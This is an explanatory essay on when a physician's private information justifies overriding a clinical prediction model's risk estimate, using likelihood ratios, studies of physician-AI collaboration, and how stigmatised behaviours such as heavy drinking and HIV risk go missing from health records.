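Patient A, the hypothetical surgical patient, has a 2% risk of alcohol withdrawal. Of 1,000 patients with the same record, 20 will have withdrawal and 980 won't. If some fact outside the record is true of 10 of the 20 (50%) and 98 of the 980 (10%), its likelihood ratio is 5. Of the 108 patients with the fact, 10 will have withdrawal, a risk of 9.3%. The formula gives the same odds, since 2/98 × 5 is 10/98. The 892 patients without the fact have a risk of 1.1%.

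Preventive care is worth giving when the risk is above the threshold t. If the model's prediction is p, the fact takes the patient exactly to the threshold when its likelihood ratio equals

[t/(1 − t)] / [p/(1 − p)]

With the threshold at 5%, the top of this fraction is 5/95. For Patient A, the bottom is 2/98, so the result is about 2.6. A fact needs a ratio above that to justify giving him preventive care. A ratio of 2, for example, would raise his risk only to about 4%. For Patient B, whose predicted risk is 8%, the bottom is 8/92 and the result is about 0.61. Her physician needs a reassuring fact with a ratio below that to justify withholding care.

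These requirements are modest compared with a broken leg because the predictions for patients A and B are already near the threshold. If Glotz went to the cinema on one in 20 Fridays when his leg was broken, the broken leg would have a likelihood ratio of about 1/170, enough to lower his probability of going from 90% to 5%. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.5% would need a ratio of more than 10 to justify treatment, and one with a predicted risk of 50% would need a ratio below 0.06 to justify withholding it. A physician who rejects predictions of 8% and 50% for the same reason is probably wrong in one of the two cases.

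### Evidence the model has already counted

The likelihood ratio must compare patients with the same inputs, which is the rule's hardest requirement to meet. Published ratios usually compare all patients who have the disease with all those who don't, and a physician's experience probably gives her the same sort of comparison.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk of dying after an operation, and the surgeon disagrees because the patient is very thin and the model doesn't include weight. In this invented example, 40% of all surgical patients who die are very thin, compared with 10% of those who survive. That ratio of 4 would raise the patient's risk to 31%. But the model includes albumin, a blood protein that is often low in badly nourished people, and this patient's is low. Among patients with low albumin, 60% of those who die are very thin, compared with 50% of those who survive, so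 the right ratio is 1.2 and the risk rises only to 12%.

The albumin test is a *proxy* here, a recorded item that stands in for something unrecorded. The surgeon who multiplies by 4 counts the patient's poor nourishment twice. She can make the same mistake with facts the model already uses. If Patient B has a normal pulse and the model uses pulse, the 8% already allows for it, so her physician can't lower the figure again for that reason.

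A fact can also be more informative about patients with certain inputs than about patients in general. Patient B's predicted risk is high partly because of abnormal blood tests. Suppose she takes a medicine that disturbs those tests and isn't among the model's inputs. Among all patients, taking the medicine may be unrelated to withdrawal. But among 100 patients with B's record, perhaps one of the eight who will have withdrawal takes it, against 46 of the 92 who won't. The ratio is 0.25, and her risk falls to about 2%. The medicine would be a good reason to reject the output, because it explains why the model overestimated her risk.

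Physicians also have to be careful when they combine several reasons, because those reasons may rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70 and raises the risk to 6.5%. If the physician and the AI rely on independent evidence, two flags raise the risk to 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on a scan, and always flag the same patients, the second flag leaves the risk at 6.5%.

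*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of new information as how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both that information and an existing set of decisions than with the decisions alone. This value can be small because the information has little to do with the outcome, or because whoever made the decisions had already used it or something equivalent. To find out what physicians add to a model, one can treat their judgments as the new information and the model's predictions as the existing decisions.

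### How a good prediction can make decisions worse

Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent *correlation neglect*. Agarwal and colleagues found something like it in an experiment with radiologists, who treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues work out mathematically how much harm this mistake can do.

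In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity. She has some findings of her own, and an AI gives her the average of the findings it has. A fraction λ of the AI's findings are ones she already knows. She understands how reliable both sources are, but she combines them as if λ were zero. Let k stand for how much everyone knows in advance, h for how informative her own findings are, and a for how informative the AI's are. (Each is a precision, the inverse of a variance.) Without the AI, her average squared error is 1/(k + h). With it, the error is

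1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

The first term would be her error if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for their overlap.

Suppose k and h are both 1, and the physician has ten findings. The AI has five, four of which she already knows, so a is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. Her error is 0.50 on her own and 0.528 after she sees the AI's estimate. If she allowed for the overlap perfectly, her error would fall to 0.493. The AI's estimate therefore contains useful information, but counting four findings twice increases her error more than the fifth finding reduces it.

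Amin and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's estimate always helps such a person if fewer than half of the AI's findings overlap with hers. If more than half do, seeing the estimate helps only when a is greater than (k + h)(2λ − 1). In the example that threshold is 1.2, so the AI would have to be more informative than she is, and she would then do better to adopt its estimate outright.

These results come from a theory in which a person makes only one mistake, counting shared evidence twice. Real radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight, which would reduce the damage from double counting, so the exact cutoff of one half probably shouldn't guide any hospital's policy. But the theory does show that physicians need more than an accurate model; they also need to know what information it has already used. Amin and colleagues suggest training, or screens that separate new information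 from what the physician already has.

### Patients whom no algorithm can tell apart

A physician rarely knows the likelihood ratio of her private information, but researchers can test whether physicians' judgments contain any information a model lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) begins with patients whose records are identical. If physicians can tell which of these patients will do badly, they must know something that isn't in the record.

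Few patients have identical records, so the test uses a looser definition. The researchers choose a class of algorithms, such as all simple decision trees, and look for groups of patients within which none of those algorithms is much use. Formally, a group is *indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group. Here X is the patient's record, Y is the outcome, α is a small number, and the covariance measures whether the prediction and the outcome rise and fall together. The researchers then check whether physicians' judgments are related to outcomes within each group.

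For example, suppose that 20 of 100 indistinguishable patients will have the event. Physicians flag 30 of the 100, including 12 of the 20 who will have the event. The algorithms can do no better than predict about 20% for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. Predicting 40% for the flagged patients and 11% for the rest reduces the error to 0.143. In this group, a physician's flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, just enough to justify treating someone in Patient A's position.

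Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Physicians must decide which to admit, and guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and recent fainting. Patients who score 0 or 1 out of 23 can usually go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital in that time.

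The score did about as well as the physicians. Only about 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, but physicians admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who had a bad outcome and 76% of those who did not. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have meant admitting 98% of the first group and 67% of the second.

Even so, the physicians had information that the score lacked. In a sample of 2,893 patients, there were 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, so exact matching was impractical. The researchers instead used those patients to form seven groups that decision trees with up to three successive questions could hardly divide further. Among the remaining 724 patients, physicians' decisions still tracked outcomes within the seven groups.

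This extra information made little difference to overall accuracy. Adding the physicians' decisions to the groups reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. Physicians' judgments were most useful in one of the seven groups. A policy that consulted them only there, and automated the other 86% of decisions, would have caught 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes and wrongly admitted 53.6% of the rest. For the same test patients, the physicians' figures were 99.7% and 77.0%. Under guidelines, such a rule should catch at least 99% of patients with bad outcomes, so hospitals probably couldn't use this policy. Still, the result suggests that a physician's disagreement deserves more weight for some patients than for others.

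We can't tell from this result where the physicians got their information. It may have come from examining the patient, or from parts of the record that the score doesn't use but a better model could. Admission may also make urgent treatment more likely, which would make physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues think this is a limited problem because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment.

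Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the same method on 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight leading algorithms looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and did about equally well overall. On 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms answered yes. Of these patients, the three radiologists correctly ruled out the condition in 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of those who didn't have it, but detected it in only 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of those who did.

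Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients, using a measure of correlation that gives zero to an algorithm that predicts a collapsed lung for every patient. The radiologists' results look weaker when correct answers are counted instead. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The first radiologist rejected the algorithms' answer 35 times and was right 18 times. The second was right in 20 of 49 rejections, and the third in 8 of 15. In total, the algorithms were correct for 106 patients, and the three radiologists for 107, 97 and 107.

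The first radiologist's "no" had a likelihood ratio of about 0.37, so it lowered the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%. That is still well above any sensible threshold for investigating further, so a physician treating the patient should usually have acted on the algorithms' answer anyway. The radiologists' judgments were informative, but not enough to justify most of their rejections.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they could not use anything they might have learned by examining the patient. Alur and colleagues therefore treat the results as a minimum for what physicians can add. But the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so the comparison may favour radiologists if they tend to read X-rays the same way.

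### Whether a feeling can count

Physicians often can't name the fact that worries them. A child looks wrong, or a patient seems too well for the number on the screen. These impressions are harder to point to than Meehl's broken leg, which anyone can see, but the likelihood-ratio rule doesn't require the physician to explain her information. If she has a certain feeling more often about patients who turn out to be seriously ill than about other patients, the feeling has a likelihood ratio that researchers can measure.

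*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2012) covered 3,890 children and teenagers seen in Belgian primary care. Clinicians recorded their findings and whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. They judged the illness not to be severe in 3,369 cases, and six of these patients later went into hospital with a serious infection.

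The clinicians had a bad feeling about two of the six children who had a serious infection and about 44 of the 3,363 who did not. The likelihood ratio is 33.3% divided by 1.3%, or 25.5. The risk of serious infection was about 0.2% overall, but a little over 4%, or one in 23, among the children who prompted the feeling. That is presumably high enough to justify another look at the child or a phone call the next day, but not treating every such child for a serious infection.

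With only six serious infections, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 7.9 to 82. Even 7.9 is more than Patient A's physician would need. But the study compared the feeling with clinicians' own assessment, not with a prediction model, so a good model might already account for some of what caused it. The feeling was closely associated with things a clinician could record, such as drowsiness, abnormal breathing and a child who didn't laugh. It was also much more common when parents said this illness was different from previous ones. If a model included these, a gut feeling would probably add less to it.

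The study gives much better grounds for trusting a clinician's alarm than a clinician's reassurance. Clinicians had no bad feeling about four of the six seriously ill children, so the absence of a bad feeling has a likelihood ratio of about 0.68. That is too weak to justify withholding care from Patient B, even if the figure applied in such a different setting.

An untested feeling might be just as informative, or it might be worthless, and the physician's experience can easily mislead her about which. Suppose she has seen 100 patients with the same record as Patient B and felt sure that 75 of them would be fine. Seventy of those 75 were, so she was right 93% of the time, but 92% of all the patients were fine. She also felt sure about five of the eight who weren't, so her feeling has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and lowers the risk only from 8% to 6.7%. All 75 should have had preventive care.

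A physician can still treat an untested feeling as a reason to examine the patient again or ask another question. If she finds a fact that explains the feeling, she can weigh that fact, but she shouldn't also count the feeling as evidence.

### When a patient may have stopped his tablets

A physician's private information justifies disbelieving a valid output and acting differently only if it is true, absent from the model's inputs, relevant to the predicted outcome, and strong enough to move the patient's risk across the threshold for action. Suppose a model gives a man who has just had a kidney transplant a 15% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, and the hospital arranges home visits for patients whose risk is above 30%. His physician suspects that he has stopped taking his anti-rejection tablets.

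The model may not include whether patients take their tablets, but it may include the level of the drug in their blood. If the patient's blood level is already recorded as low, the model's 15% partly accounts for the missed tablets, so the physician's knowledge of them adds less than she thinks.

The fact must also be relevant to the outcome the model predicts. Missing his tablets might damage the man's kidney over several months without bringing him back to hospital within 30 days. The physician should then talk to him urgently about the tablets, but she would have no reason to think the 15% estimate was wrong.

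If the fact is new and relevant, it needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2.4 to raise his risk from 15% to 30%. Suppose the ratio is 3 and one in 20 patients with his record has stopped taking the tablets. His risk is then about 35% if he has stopped and 14% if he hasn't.

But the physician only suspects that he has stopped, so his risk lies between the two figures. If she thinks he is as likely to have stopped as not, his risk is about 24%, and the model's recommendation stands. Her suspicion would justify arranging the home visits only if she were nearly 80% sure.

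## How do behaviours hidden by stigma change the comparison?

A transplant patient who has stopped taking his tablets may hide this because he expects a lecture. People are often even more secretive about heavy drinking, drug use and some sexual practices. These are *stigmatised behaviours*, which patients hide or clinicians leave out of the notes for fear of judgment or a penalty. Some of them greatly change a patient's risk but are often missing from the data used in prediction models. A physician who knows about such a behaviour therefore has an unusually good reason to disagree with a model, though patients may hide it from physicians too.

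### How a behaviour drops out of the record

A model can use a behaviour only if the patient discloses it, usually because a clinician asked, and the clinician enters it in a part of the record the model uses. The law must also allow the people who build and run the model to see the entry.

Patients often withhold medically relevant information from clinicians. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,510 American adults online in two samples, one with an average age of 36 and the other aged 50 and over. In the younger sample, 81% said they had avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven things, such as that they disagreed with the advice or had an unhealthy diet, as did 61% of the older sample. About one in five had concealed that they weren't taking a medicine as instructed.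 The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured.

None of the seven questions concerned alcohol, illegal drugs or sex. A second paper from the same surveys, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019), covers more painful subjects. Its percentages include only people who had been through the experience in question. In each of the two samples, 42% of those who had suffered abuse had kept it from a clinician. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 38% and 37%. In more than half of these cases, one reason was that the patient didn't want the information in their medical record.

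These figures overstate how often any one physician lacks the information, because a person who once hid something from one doctor may have told the next. But people who conceal things from doctors may also conceal them in a survey. Patients in poorer health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, perhaps only because they see clinicians more often.

Clinicians also fail to ask about these behaviours. *A Survey of Primary Care Clinician Experiences With Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Decision Support* (Agovi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 public clinics in Texas that had added a sexual history questionnaire to their record system. Only 33 of 284 clinicians replied. Fifteen of them knew the questionnaire existed, and nine had ever used it. Clinicians with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so actual use may have been lower. Some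 complained that the questions took too long or made them uncomfortable.

Even when clinicians know about a behaviour, they don't always write it down. *Clinical recognition and recording of alcohol disorders by clinicians in primary and secondary care* (Alex Mitchell and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of 48 studies, found that among patients with an alcohol use disorder, family doctors recognised 42% but made a correct entry in the records of only 27%. Hospital staff recognised 52% and recorded 37%.

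Of 100 patients with an alcohol problem, roughly 27 have it in the family doctor's records. The doctor knows of another 14 or so and has not noticed the problem in the remaining 58. These figures are rough because they combine percentages from different studies, and both percentages are uncertain (the 42% of cases that doctors recognise could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 62%). If the figures are approximately right, the doctor knows of only one in five of the patients whom a model relying on the records would miss.

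In the United States, the law can also keep a behaviour out of the data. Congress wanted people with addictions to seek treatment without fear of losing a job or being prosecuted. A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, generally requires addiction treatment programmes with federal support to get a patient's written consent before sharing records. The current version, which programmes had to follow by 16 February 2026, is looser than earlier ones. A patient can sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and administration, and hospitals that receive the records can mostly share them under ordinary health privacy rules, but not for use against the patient in court.

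Patients can still refuse to let a methadone clinic share their records, and a surgeon may then find nothing about the treatment in the hospital's record. But the regulation doesn't cover most of what a family doctor writes about a patient's drinking, because it applies only to people and units that present themselves as providing addiction treatment.

In 2015 Austin Frakt and Nicholas Bagley reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency behind Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, was removing claims related to substance use from the files it gave researchers. It removed about 4.5% of hospital claims in Medicare and 8% in Medicaid. The agency has since restored the claims, but any model trained on the earlier files was built without many of the hospital stays of people who drank or used drugs.

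### One score for two kinds of patient

Suppose that the imaginary withdrawal model has no direct information about drinking. Patients with the same record then get the same output whether they drink heavily or not. These are the invented figures for patients whose records match those of Patients A and B:

| Record | Share who drink heavily | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Model's output |
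|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Patient B | 50% | 14% | 2% | 8% |

Each output is an average of two risks, weighted by how many patients have each. For Patient A that is 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2%, and for Patient B it is 0.50 × 14% + 0.50 × 2% = 8%. The model is perfectly calibrated for both records, so 20 of every 1,000 patients with A's record will have withdrawal. But someone who knew about each patient's drinking would put the risk at 11% for 100 of them and 1% for the other 900.

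Preventive care is worth giving when the risk is above 5%, so finding out whether a patient drinks heavily can reverse either decision. If Patient A drinks heavily, his risk is 11%, and he should have preventive care even though the output doesn't support it. If Patient B doesn't drink heavily, her risk is 2%, and she doesn't need the sedatives. Finding out can also confirm either decision, since A may be one of the 900 and B may drink heavily.

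To separate the two kinds of patient, the model needs either an entry about drinking or a better proxy for it. Patient B's abnormal blood tests are already a proxy, and they explain why half of the patients with her record drink heavily, compared with a tenth of those with Patient A's. But a probability of one half still leaves the greatest possible uncertainty about whether she drinks heavily.

Her physician can therefore contribute a lot, but only by knowing, or being fairly sure, whether she drinks heavily. Patient A's risk reaches 5% when the chance that he drinks heavily is 40%, since 0.40 × 11% + 0.60 × 1% = 5%. Patient B's risk falls to 5% when the chance that she drinks heavily is 25%. So a strong suspicion is enough to justify giving A preventive care, but B's physician must be at least 75% sure that she doesn't drink heavily before withholding it. By the likelihood-ratio rule, applied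 to the drinking itself, A's physician needs evidence at least six times as common among heavy drinkers as among other patients with his record. B's physician needs evidence at least three times as common among patients with her record who don't drink heavily as among those who do.

### When the outcome goes unrecorded too

Stigma can also hide the event that the model is supposed to predict. Staff who don't know that a patient drinks may attribute his confusion from alcohol withdrawal after surgery to the anaesthetic or an infection, and record it as ordinary delirium.

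Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients with A's record have withdrawal, and the staff recognise only 20 of them. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 2% risk. If the hospital checks the model against new records, it will again find 20 cases in 1,000, so the model will look perfectly calibrated, although the true risk is 3%. If all ten unrecognised cases are heavy drinkers, the true risk for heavy drinkers is 21% rather than 11%. Checking more records won't reveal the error, because the same staff will have missed cases in those too.

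Misrecorded diagnoses also distort any comparison between the model and the physician. If a physician correctly predicts alcohol withdrawal but a colleague records something else, the prediction will count as a mistake in the hospital's figures. The case for preventive care is then stronger than the model or its validation suggests, but only for patients whose drinking nobody recorded.

### Predicting HIV from indirect signs

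HIV prevention is a real example. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. It works extremely well, but physicians often don't know who needs it. *A Review of HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Streamlining Strategies* explains that they are short of time and never establish whether there is a reason to prescribe it for many patients. Two American teams therefore tried to find likely candidates from routine records.

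Krakower, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm*, used the records of about 1.16 million patients of Atrius Health, a group practice in Massachusetts. Only 150 of these patients received a new HIV diagnosis between 2007 and 2015. The records didn't include the sex of patients' partners, so physicians on the team proposed 180 items that might indicate risk, such as tests for rectal infections. The best-performing method, a form of regression called LASSO that drops inputs that add little to the prediction, kept 23 of these items.

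Many of the 23 predictors are proxies for sex or drug use, including a diagnosis of syphilis, injections of a penicillin used to treat it, and a medicine for opioid addiction. Each positive gonorrhoea test in the past two years multiplies the predicted odds of HIV infection by more than 20. Each recent HIV test also raises the odds, by a factor of about 1.7, presumably because patients and physicians tend to arrange tests when they are worried. The model therefore partly reflects suspicions that patients or physicians already had, as did the sepsis models that learned from clinicians' orders.

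When Krakower and colleagues tested the model on Atrius patients seen in 2016, its c statistic was 0.91. There were only 16 new diagnoses, so the true value could plausibly have been as low as 0.81. At Fenway Health, a Boston centre that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities, the model's c statistic was 0.77.

The team proposed alerting physicians to roughly the top 2% of patients. At Atrius in 2016, this would have flagged 9,515 patients, including six of the 16 who received a new HIV diagnosis. Flagging 9% would have caught 15 of the 16, but physicians would have had to discuss PrEP with 48,533 people. The records of nine of the ten patients missed by the stricter cutoff therefore contained some sign of their risk, but whether their physicians were alerted would have depended on how many of these conversations the practice was willing to have.

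Nearly two thirds of the patients seen between 2007 and 2015 had no recorded risk factor, and the researchers gave them a score of zero. That can't be right for all of them, since some had presumably not told anyone about behaviour that put them at risk. Krakower and colleagues offer several explanations for low scores among patients who later had HIV. The patient may not have mentioned the behaviour, or the clinician may not have asked about it. The clinician may also have failed to record it, or recorded it only in free text, which the model didn't use. Or the patient may have gone to a walk-in clinic elsewhere.

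The model predicted 2.3 new HIV cases per 100,000 patients in 2016, and the practice found 3.0. Excluding three patients who had no earlier records there, the observed rate was 2.4, which Krakower and colleagues consider good calibration. But the match rests on 13 cases across the whole practice, so it is little evidence that any one patient's score is accurate. The count also omits undiagnosed infections. A man who never mentions sex with men may never have an HIV test, which keeps his score low. If he has HIV, the data still list him as a patient without it, and the model's low prediction appears correct.

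### The Kaiser model and the women it missed

The second team, Marcus, Hurley and colleagues (2019), had richer records, including some data on which men had sex with men, which Atrius lacked. For *Use of electronic health record data and machine learning*, they worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, in Northern California. Kaiser Permanente's *Prediction tool could identify more patients at risk of getting HIV* reports that the team analysed the records of 3.7 million patients to predict infection within three years, and kept 44 of 81 variables. According to MDedge, these included urine tests positive for cocaine or methadone, medicines for erectile dysfunction, diagnoses of depression and anal warts, and living in an area where HIV is common.

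Physician's Weekly reports that the model had a c statistic of 0.84 on patients whose data were not used to build it. When set to flag 2.2% of these patients, the model identified 32 of the 69 men and none of the 14 women who were later diagnosed.

One of the researchers, the infectious disease physician Jonathan Volk, explained that a woman's risk may depend on her partner's behaviour, which her own record doesn't contain. She may not know about it either, because partners who inject drugs or have sex with other men may hide this from her for the same reasons they would hide it from a doctor. Her physician could ask her everything about her own behaviour, get truthful answers, and still have no reason to disagree with a low score.

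A later model did better by concentrating on women. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction model for women* used records from the south-eastern United States, including 1,458 women with a new diagnosis, and added data on social conditions in the places where patients lived. The model's c statistic was 0.89, and more than half of its 20 most influential inputs were social conditions. However, it had to classify 20% of women as high risk to catch 83% of those who were later diagnosed. With a cutoff that classified 5% as high risk, it caught 42%. Neighbourhood data can show where women are at greater risk, but not which of them have a partner with HIV.

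### What happened when physicians received the alerts

An alert is useful here because a physician can respond to it with a conversation. *Using Electronic Health Records to Improve HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis Care* (Volk, Leyden and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of this approach at Kaiser Permanente. The trial assigned 121 primary care providers in San Francisco either to usual care or to receive a message before appointments with high-risk patients. Across 5,051 appointments, PrEP care, which could be only a discussion or a referral, began within 90 days in 6.0% of cases with the messages and 4.5% without them. This difference could easily be due to chance.

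The messages seem to have worked for providers who already treated people with HIV, whose patients started PrEP care at about 2.6 times the usual rate. The messages made no detectable difference for other providers. Kaiser Permanente's *Decision support trial reflects challenges of expanding HIV prevention* reports that only 12 of the physicians already treated people with HIV, six in each arm of the trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

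The message gave neither the patient's risk nor the reasons for it. Volk suggests that physicians unfamiliar with HIV may need those reasons to see why they should raise the subject, and may be less comfortable talking about sex. A physician who receives only a name can't tell whether the alert reflects something she already knows. If she thinks the patient is in a faithful marriage, she may ignore the alert even if the patient is one it was meant to help.

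A pilot at three community health centres was more encouraging. Krakower, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing an Automated Prediction Model to Improve Prescribing of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, report that 0.09% of patients there started PrEP, compared with 0.02% at similar clinics without the tool. That is only about 30 of 33,803 patients, and the pilot did not assign clinics at random. In interviews, clinicians said the tool's alerts helped most with patients who, because of stigma, would not have raised the subject themselves.

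Physicians otherwise tend to miss these patients. In focus groups for *HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis practices in Florida, USA*, clinicians said that patients who know about their risk and about PrEP often bring it up, and that such requests had led the clinicians to write their first PrEP prescriptions. A physician who waits for requests will therefore hear mostly from patients who are well informed and not too embarrassed to ask.

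The published trial and the pilot show whether alerts lead to discussions and prescriptions, but not whether they prevent infections. Better evidence is some years away. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care's *Predictive Analytics and Clinical Decision Support to Improve PrEP Prescribing (PrEDICT)* describes a trial of model-based alerts at 16 community health centres. BiotechHunter lists the trial as starting in April 2025 and completing its main measurements in July 2029.

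### How good are physicians' suspicions?

In the HIV studies, the model's data often included a hint that the physician had overlooked. A physician who claims to have information missing from the model has to know about the patient's behaviour, but physicians' beliefs about who drinks, uses drugs or has risky sex come from many sources besides knowledge.

*Clinician Suspicion of an Alcohol Problem* (Daniel Vinson and colleagues, 2013) measured how accurately clinicians judge whether a patient has an alcohol problem. After ordinary appointments with 94 American primary care clinicians, 1,699 patients filled in an anonymous questionnaire about their drinking, and the clinicians separately noted whether they thought each patient had an alcohol problem. The clinicians suspected a problem in 27% of the patients whose answers indicated one and in 2% of the others.

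A suspicion therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 13. If that figure applied to patients with A's record, his physician's suspicion would raise the chance that A drinks heavily from 10% to 60%, and his risk of withdrawal to 7%, which is enough to justify preventive care. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the model may already account for some of the signs that made the physician suspicious, but such a suspicion can still be worth acting on.

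The clinicians in that study had just spent an appointment with the patient, and many had probably known the patient for years, so their record isn't evidence that guesses based on a patient's clothes or address are accurate. Such guesses can also be systematically wrong. *Prevalence, Detection, and Treatment of Alcoholism in Hospitalized Patients* (Richard Moore and colleagues, 1989) screened about 2,000 people admitted to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and compared the results with what their physicians had noticed. Surgeons had detected fewer than a quarter of the patients with alcoholism. Physicians were more likely to miss it in women, patients with private insurance, and those with more education or higher incomes.

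The study is old, and physicians may have improved since. But if Patient B is a well-educated woman with good insurance, her physician should be wary of the conviction that she "is not a drinker", because that kind of conviction was most often wrong in Baltimore.

Race distorts judgments about drug use in a similar way. In a 1990 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ira Chasnoff and colleagues tested the urine of 715 pregnant women in Pinellas County, Florida. They found signs of alcohol or illegal drugs in 15.4% of the White women and 14.1% of the Black women. Florida required health workers to report mothers who had used such substances during pregnancy, and the workers reported Black women at about ten times the rate of White women.

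Prejudice may not explain the whole gap. The Black women had more often used cocaine and the White women cannabis, and staff may have thought cocaine more worth reporting, but that alone can hardly explain a tenfold difference. The county's reports would have given a badly distorted picture of who used drugs, and a model trained on them would have reproduced the distortion.

Assumptions about a patient's sexual behaviour can affect who gets PrEP. Sarah Calabrese and colleagues (2014) asked 102 medical students about a fictional male patient who had sex with men and wanted PrEP. Students who read that he was Black thought him more likely to have more unprotected sex once he was taking it than students who read that he was White. Students who expected this increase tended to be less willing to prescribe it. Because the participants were students responding to a written case, the study doesn't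 show what practising physicians do.

Actual prescriptions are consistent with the worry, though. Krakower and colleagues found that at both Atrius and Fenway, patients newly diagnosed with HIV were disproportionately Black, while patients on PrEP were disproportionately White. Insurance, mistrust of doctors and differences in who asks for PrEP could all contribute to this. Training the model on prescriptions instead of infections would have taught it to repeat this disparity.

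### Why a group's average is not private information

HIV rates in Massachusetts did differ between racial groups, but the Atrius model already includes race. In its formula, the predicted odds for a patient recorded as Black are about 5.6 times those for an otherwise identical patient recorded as White. A physician who raises the model's estimate because her patient is Black counts race twice.

Using race in a formula is contentious. Krakower and colleagues hope it will help physicians find Black patients whom they now overlook, but warn that algorithms could worsen the disparities. Either way, a physician who objects to this use of race is criticising how the developers built the model, and she has no new information about the patient's behaviour.

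Even when a model omits a group characteristic, an accurate group average usually changes the estimated risk too little to affect the decision. Suppose Patient A is a builder, the model doesn't use occupation, and 15% of builders with his record drink heavily, compared with 10% of all patients with that record. His risk of withdrawal is then 0.15 × 11% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.5%, half the 5% that would justify preventive care. To reach 5%, the physician would need a count of patients showing that 40% of such builders drink heavily.

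Treating people based on such a belief also spreads the harm unevenly. If physicians gave preventive sedatives to every builder with A's record, 85 of every 100 recipients would not be heavy drinkers. A lawyer who drinks a bottle of spirits a day might get none, because he looks respectable and his record is clean.

A's physician needs a fact about him. She may have treated him last year for a fall he had while drunk, or he may have told her about his drinking and asked her not to write it down. Surveys by Levy and colleagues suggest that such requests are plausible, given how many people withhold information to keep it out of their records. She would then know something that the model can't use, and why it is missing.

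### What it means to have heard nothing

Patient B's physician is in a different position, because physicians usually conclude that someone doesn't drink heavily from a lack of signs. The physician hasn't smelled alcohol, no colleague has mentioned it, and there is nothing about it in the notes. The strength of this evidence depends on how often these signs would have appeared if Patient B did drink heavily.

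In Vinson and colleagues' study, clinicians did not suspect a drinking problem in 73% of the patients who had one and 98% of those who did not. The absence of suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. For Patient B, it lowers the chance that she drinks heavily only from 50% to 43%, and her risk of withdrawal from 8% to 7.1%, so she should still have preventive care.

A calculation more generous to the physician leads to the same decision. In Mitchell and colleagues' meta-analysis, hospital staff recognised 52% of patients with an alcohol use disorder. Suppose that B's physician does as well and never wrongly suspects anyone. The physician's lack of suspicion would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.48, and the chance that B drinks heavily would fall to 32%. Her risk would be 5.9%, still above the threshold.

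The calculation also assumes that the physician had a fair chance to notice heavy drinking. A surgeon who has met B once, for ten minutes, to discuss her operation has had little chance. If drinking never came up, the surgeon would have heard nothing about it whether or not B drank heavily, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and B's risk is still about 8%.

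## How should the physician check the reason with the patient?

*Corroboration* means testing the reason for a rejection against what the patient says and, where the stakes justify it and the patient agrees, against further evidence. For example, the surgeon who met Patient B for ten minutes could have asked her about alcohol. Heavy drinkers often deny heavy drinking, so a "no" wouldn't have proved much, but the surgeon would still have learned more than by not asking.

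### Why the patient should hear the reason

A physician who rejects an output because of private information relies on a claim about the patient, for example that he drinks heavily. The patient usually knows best whether the claim is true, and he suffers the consequences if it is false. If their physicians are wrong, A gets sedatives he doesn't need, and B may go into withdrawal on a ward where nobody expects it. A physician who suspected a mislabelled blood sample would phone the laboratory, and should check a belief about a patient's drinking at least as carefully.

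Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, cites the philosopher Lani Watson, who says that physicians have duties to "seek, receive and impart information". They also have a duty not to seek information irrelevant to the patient's care. The physician should therefore ask about drinking only if the answer could change what she does.

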